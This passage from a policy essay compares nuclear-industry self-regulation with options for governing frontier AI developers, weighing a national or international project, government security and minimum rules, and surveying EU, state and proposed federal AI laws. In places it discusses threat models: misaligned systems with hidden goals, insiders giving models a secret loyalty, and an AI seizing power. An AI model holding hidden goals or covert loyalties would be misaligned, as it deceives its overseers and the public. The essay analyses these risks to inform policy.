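American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which usually mean something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit and calls its approach communitarian regulation. The companies shared standards, knew one another's records and felt that any one of them could bring down the rest. Wolak and Taylor also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives.

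It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because in the same years the NRC tightened its rules, staff gained experience, and companies wanted more electricity from plants they had already paid for. There was also no comparable group of American plants outside INPO.

Critics of INPO point to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage. INPO's response included a guide, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, in which it asks managers to put safety ahead of production. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) describes poor safety cultures at several plants over two decades and credits the NRC with making their owners improve. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the industry's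 problems.

The model also seems to weaken across borders. Operators around the world founded a similar association in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant belonged to it, and three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011.

#### Why AI developers would find it harder

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) brought together more than 50 companies, several times the roughly 15 AI developers that would probably have to agree to a slowdown. A large number of parties therefore doesn't rule out effective self-policing. The nuclear and AI industries differ more in several other ways.

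| Condition | American reactor operators after 1979 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | mostly regional monopolies | direct rivals for customers and staff |
| Shared loss | an accident at one hurts all | a rival's accident may win customers |
| Inspection by peers | gives away few commercial secrets | could expose the most valuable methods |
| Insurance | owners share the cost of a major accident | no comparable arrangement |
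| Regulator | can close a plant | no American agency licenses frontier models |

The most important difference between nuclear power companies and AI developers is commercial rivalry. A power company that helped a neighbour run its reactor more safely lost no customers by it, and could usually recover the cost of its own improvements through prices that state regulators approved. AI developers compete directly, and a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn more than a successful spy would. Independent evaluators reduce that problem, but they have less experience of running a frontier developer than a rival's staff do, and cannot put the same pressure on its chief executive.

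Competition does not always ruin safety. INPO continued to operate as several states opened their electricity markets from the 1990s. An NRC study of deregulation in American airlines and railways and British nuclear power found some harm to safety in all three, with causes that included financial pressure and badly handled mergers. It concluded that a reasonable safety record was still possible, and that the prospects were best where safety also made a business more productive. This is true of reactors, since one that breaks down earns nothing, but only partly true of AI developers. Customers avoid a model that makes obvious mistakes, but they may never notice a hidden goal or weak security around its weights.

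Ellis (2015), who had run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), asks in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why other industries can't replicate its success. The oil industry came closest to trying. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a White House commission considered a body modelled on INPO, which the commission's co-chairman wanted in addition to strong federal regulation. Oil companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety the following year, but they placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their lobbying organisation. Oil companies, like AI developers, compete directly and guard their technical knowledge from one another.

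## Fewer developers, or common rules for all of them

American reactor operators policed one another alongside a federal agency that could close a plant. Governments could bring similar authority to AI by reducing the number of developers, or by binding all of them to the same rules. Most proposals resemble one of four arrangements:

- **One national project:** a government merges its leading developers, or closes all but one.
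- **One international project:** several states run a single project and forbid others.
- **Government-supplied security:** a few companies keep competing, while the government protects them from thieves and spies.
- **Minimum rules:** any organisation may train advanced models if it meets the same legal requirements.

The table compares their likely effects with those of several lightly regulated competitors.

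| Arrangement | Leakage | Chance of a misaligned system | Racing at home | Racing between states | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | fewer weak links, bigger target | lower if it uses its lead for testing | mostly ends | could rise or fall | extreme |
| One international project | more nationalities on the staff, fewer states with a reason to steal | lowest, if nobody builds outside it | ends | ends among members | high, but states share it |
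| Government-supplied security | much lower for weights, less so for insights | little change | continues | probably falls | moderate |
| Minimum rules | lower at careless developers | somewhat lower | continues unless the rules limit speed | little change | low |

These are rough judgements, and how well a government carries out an arrangement may matter more than which one it chooses. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several makes much less difference than whether the version chosen is a good or bad one.

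### The case for a single national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fuller argument the same year in *Situational Awareness*. He thought that start-ups could not keep the secrets of superintelligence from Chinese spies, that such a system needed a proper chain of command, and that a secure lead would give the United States time to make it safe. He expected the government to contract with companies, much as it does for fighter aircraft, so his version wouldn't require outright nationalisation.

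*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes a safety argument for fewer developers that doesn't depend on China. It argues that competitors may skimp on safety research and develop dangerous abilities faster than society can install guardrails. A responsible monopoly would then be better than "breakneck competition".

A single project could also spend six months on a safety mechanism without being overtaken by a domestic competitor. It would need no agreement with competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In Gan's model, a lone developer chooses the same slow pace as three developers under a common rule, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

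However, a merger might not slow development. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Pooling them would have given one project about 3.6 times OpenAI's capacity. Forethought expects bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to offset some of that gain. Readers of its note disagreed about nuclear fusion as a precedent. Progress in fusion slowed after governments concentrated their money on a few large projects, but the slowdown may have been due to either the concentration or the difficulty of fusion. A slower project would please people who worry about misaligned systems, but it would defeat the commission's purpose.

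### Concentrated power

Forethought opposes a merger mainly because of the power one project would hold. Competing developers employ people with the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. Without competitors, someone inside the project could more easily give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they covertly served one person or faction. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling anything similar. And it would probably work very closely with the president, who could not give five separate companies as much attention. Together, these conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it permanently.

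A law could require the project to publish its risk analyses, stay out of lobbying and the media, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because the government could repeal them and the project would be powerful enough to ignore them. When companies compete, by contrast, one that refuses to sell its best model loses customers to a rival.

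Some readers of the note replied that if a misaligned system took power away from people, it would make no difference how many companies there had been. Others objected that pluralism isn't always good, since nobody wants many independent owners of weapons of mass destruction.

The disagreement depends a good deal on how likely misalignment is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would remove two points of risk and add five, while someone who puts it at 50% should support it, because it would remove ten points and add five.

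That calculation also assumes the project is run competently. One reader's main worry was that the president would appoint a leader who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. With several developers, one bad appointment does less damage.

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but lists several ways this could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several projects, regulation might fail to restrain racing at home, or China might not respond as strongly as expected. Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. For example, if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

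### The response from China

A bigger lead over China gives the United States less reason to hurry. Pooling American chips could extend that lead and so reduce racing, but only if China didn't react. Forethought thinks a merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. An American government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

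By Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe is 81% if three American developers and one Chinese developer race as equals. Merging the three American developers leaves two competitors and lowers the chance to 53%, but a common rule for every developer would lower it to 6%. The comparison doesn't account for the merged project's larger size, which might discourage or alarm China.

Supporters of racing often describe the United States and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that the race has no finish line. They argue that knowledge leaks so readily that faster American progress also speeds up China's. They acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades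 in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where success depends on factories and practical skill. Their point about leakage also applies less to a national project than to today's companies, because a project that sold and published nothing would reveal less to its rivals.

Secrecy also carries risks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller warns that a state may attack a rival's AI project because of what it believes the project can do, even if the belief is false. A single national project would be an obvious target. A fast, secret national project would also worry two other contributors, who disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast and transparent race could be safer than a long period of uncertainty, while Miles Brundage thinks speed itself makes developers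 cut corners.

### One international project

The most ambitious proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy and two colleagues described in 2023. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and enforce a ban on anyone else developing it, while companies could go on building narrower tools. This would remove the race between states as well as the one within them, and only one organisation could build a misaligned system.

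The proposal doesn't explain how to persuade governments to agree, which is the hardest part. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until controls were working. The leader in AI would face similar suspicion. Members would also have to find any secret project outside the consortium, which would get harder every year as training became cheaper.

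An international project would have mixed effects on leakage. Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project through an ally, and A. Q. Khan took German centrifuge designs from a Dutch partner. An international project would have many more openings of this kind for spies. But if China were a member, it would have less need to steal, and the remaining thieves would mostly be weaker states and criminals.

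The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has instead proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries. No single laboratory would hold all the power, but each would be another place secrets could leak from. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest a less demanding "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI systems easy to tell from civilian ones. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since governments could exclude non-members from valuable markets. The cartel could make arms control easier, but it would do little about a misaligned civilian system.

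### Government protection for several developers

A government could also leave the companies separate and help protect them. It could vet their staff, warn them about foreign spies, send its own hackers to test their defences and provide secure sites. Forethought expects that the American government would be willing to help because it wants to keep model weights from China. Alternatively, the government could set a high security standard and leave companies to meet it themselves, since the profits at stake would make the expense worthwhile for them.

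A subsidy can persuade developers to buy protection that none of them would buy for itself. In the earlier example of five developers that share a secret, protection cost each developer $150 million, and a developer with four unprotected rivals would pay only $41 million for it. A subsidy of just over $109 million each would persuade every developer to buy protection, whatever the others did. Once all five had it, each would pay up to $100 million to keep it, so the subsidy could fall to $50 million each. A legal requirement would have the same effect without public money. It also wouldn't put any developer at a disadvantage, because its domestic rivals would bear the same cost and delay.

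Better security would probably ease the race between states, since a country that doesn't expect its models to be stolen can count on keeping more of its lead. It wouldn't make companies' systems better aligned or stop the companies from competing.

If only developers with official protection may build frontier models, officials can also control who competes, favouring some companies and punishing others. The government's relations with developers are already uneven. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

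### The case for more competition

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that customers get safer and cheaper products when they can choose among many developers. A company choosing between two equally capable models will probably prefer the one less likely to embarrass it, so developers have a reason to compete on safety. Frazier also fears that a few large companies would gain too much influence over their regulators. Strict rules could then keep today's training methods in place even if somebody discovered safer ones.

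Frazier's main example is the American telegraph. Western Union bought up its competitors and neglected its network. In 1883 it charged 38 cents for ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier attributes the difference to competition in Europe. But the British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a state monopoly since 1870, so the English price supports a well-run public project at least as strongly as it supports competition.

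Frazier concedes that more developers at the frontier may make a loss of control or the theft of weights more likely. He accepts that risk because he considers stagnation under a monopoly certain, which seems too strong. The harms he accepts are also harder to undo. Customers whom a monopoly overcharges for telegrams can campaign for reform, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Nor can customers tell which model is safer if the flaw is a hidden goal, and they have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people.

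The stronger argument for competition is that it checks power. Rival developers can find faults in one another's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and no single company can decide who gets to use advanced AI. A handful of developers may provide most of that benefit, since two are enough to end a monopoly. A twentieth would add little scrutiny and create another place from which secrets can leak.

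#### Fewer competitors with more resources

Frazier would use public money to bring in new developers by giving start-ups access to data and government-owned computing centres. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would support fewer developers. In their model, extra resources make AGI safer only when there are few competitors. A government would therefore have to limit the number of developers before funding them, because many competing developers would spend the extra money on speed.

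They also think a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances by making rivals less anxious to hurry. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar model. A public developer far behind the frontier would probably have little influence on the leaders, while one close enough to influence them would be another target for thieves. Converting an existing developer into a cautious one avoids adding a target.

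Forethought suggests a different compromise, in which a central project does only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. One organisation would control the most dangerous step, but not how the models are used. Every company that held the weights would have to keep them very secure, or the arrangement would lose much of its security advantage.

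### Binding rules in December 2026

No country has adopted any of the merger proposals. Governments have moved further on minimum rules, although in the United States only individual states have passed them.

| Law | Status | Main duties apply to | Security and safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force for general-purpose models | models on the European market, presumed dangerous enough above 10^25 FLOP | test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model and its hardware, report serious incidents |
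| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | large frontier developers | publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a framework that covers weight security, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | takes effect at the start of 2027 | large frontier developers | similar to California's, plus independent audits |
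| FRONTIER Act | federal bill, not passed | three tiers of developers above 10^26 FLOP | minimum standards, yearly audits, emergency orders |

#### Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. These began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and order a model off the European market.

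The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but doesn't specify a level. Under a voluntary code published in July 2025, developers should protect their weights at least against insiders and attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly SL3. A foreign intelligence service could therefore still steal the weights of a developer that meets the code.

#### The American states

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and every three months it must summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models internally (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish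 basic information about their models, but they don't need a public framework, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its own framework, but a company that follows a weak framework can still be badly protected.

New York's fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example where protection costs $150 million, a fine would have to be just over $109 million to make protection worthwhile for a company whose four rivals had none. Europe's maximum fine exceeds that only for developers with turnover above about $3.6 billion. The state laws probably work more through publicity and fear of lawsuits after an accident than through fines.

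#### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and lists no later action. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

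The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including cybersecurity for weights, so developers couldn't set themselves an easy standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers. Every developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a framework and a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would have to give a licensed independent body continuing access to its records, so that the body could judge whether the developer was controlling its risks well enough.

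"Well enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a generous test for a company that believes its models will cure diseases. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation would have to last about 110 days to exceed the $109 million in the example.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and it is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. One national standard would be simpler to follow, but if it proved too weak, states could no longer make up for it.

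#### Who escapes

The revenue thresholds in New York's law and the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act miss some important developers. A laboratory without products, such as Safe Superintelligence, could spend billions and still fall below them. Anthropic's proposed framework avoids this gap. It would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

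Thresholds based on training computation also become less protective as methods improve. If recent progress continues, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in two years with far less computation, and so fall outside the American laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but would also exempt more developers with dangerous models.

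The bill's security duty covers only a developer's unpublished weights, and it doesn't mention algorithmic insights. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so much of the law might not apply to a national project. All these rules mostly don't apply to Chinese developers unless they do business where the rules are in force. Europe could remove a Chinese model from its market, but that wouldn't stop its developer from training the next one.

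#### Whether any rule limits speed

None of the laws in force, or due to take effect in January, limits how fast a developer may advance. They require tests and reports, which take time, but a developer can hire more people to do them. In Gan's model, developers also respond to a bigger safety requirement by going faster, so the requirement lowers the risk far less than a limit on speed would.

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on fresh evidence. These orders would apply to one developer at a time, and they wouldn't help if every developer were moving too fast but none posed an imminent danger. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model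 on these grounds.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft, which senators were working on in September, that would let the government block unsafe models and create a duty of care for AI companies.

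Only the more radical proposals would slow the whole industry. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. Crowell & Moring expect the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress to push for AI legislation, but the president has dismissed calls for a slowdown and can veto a bill. Even if the act became law, it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. Chinese developers a few months behind could use the pause to catch up, unless their government imposed a similar one.
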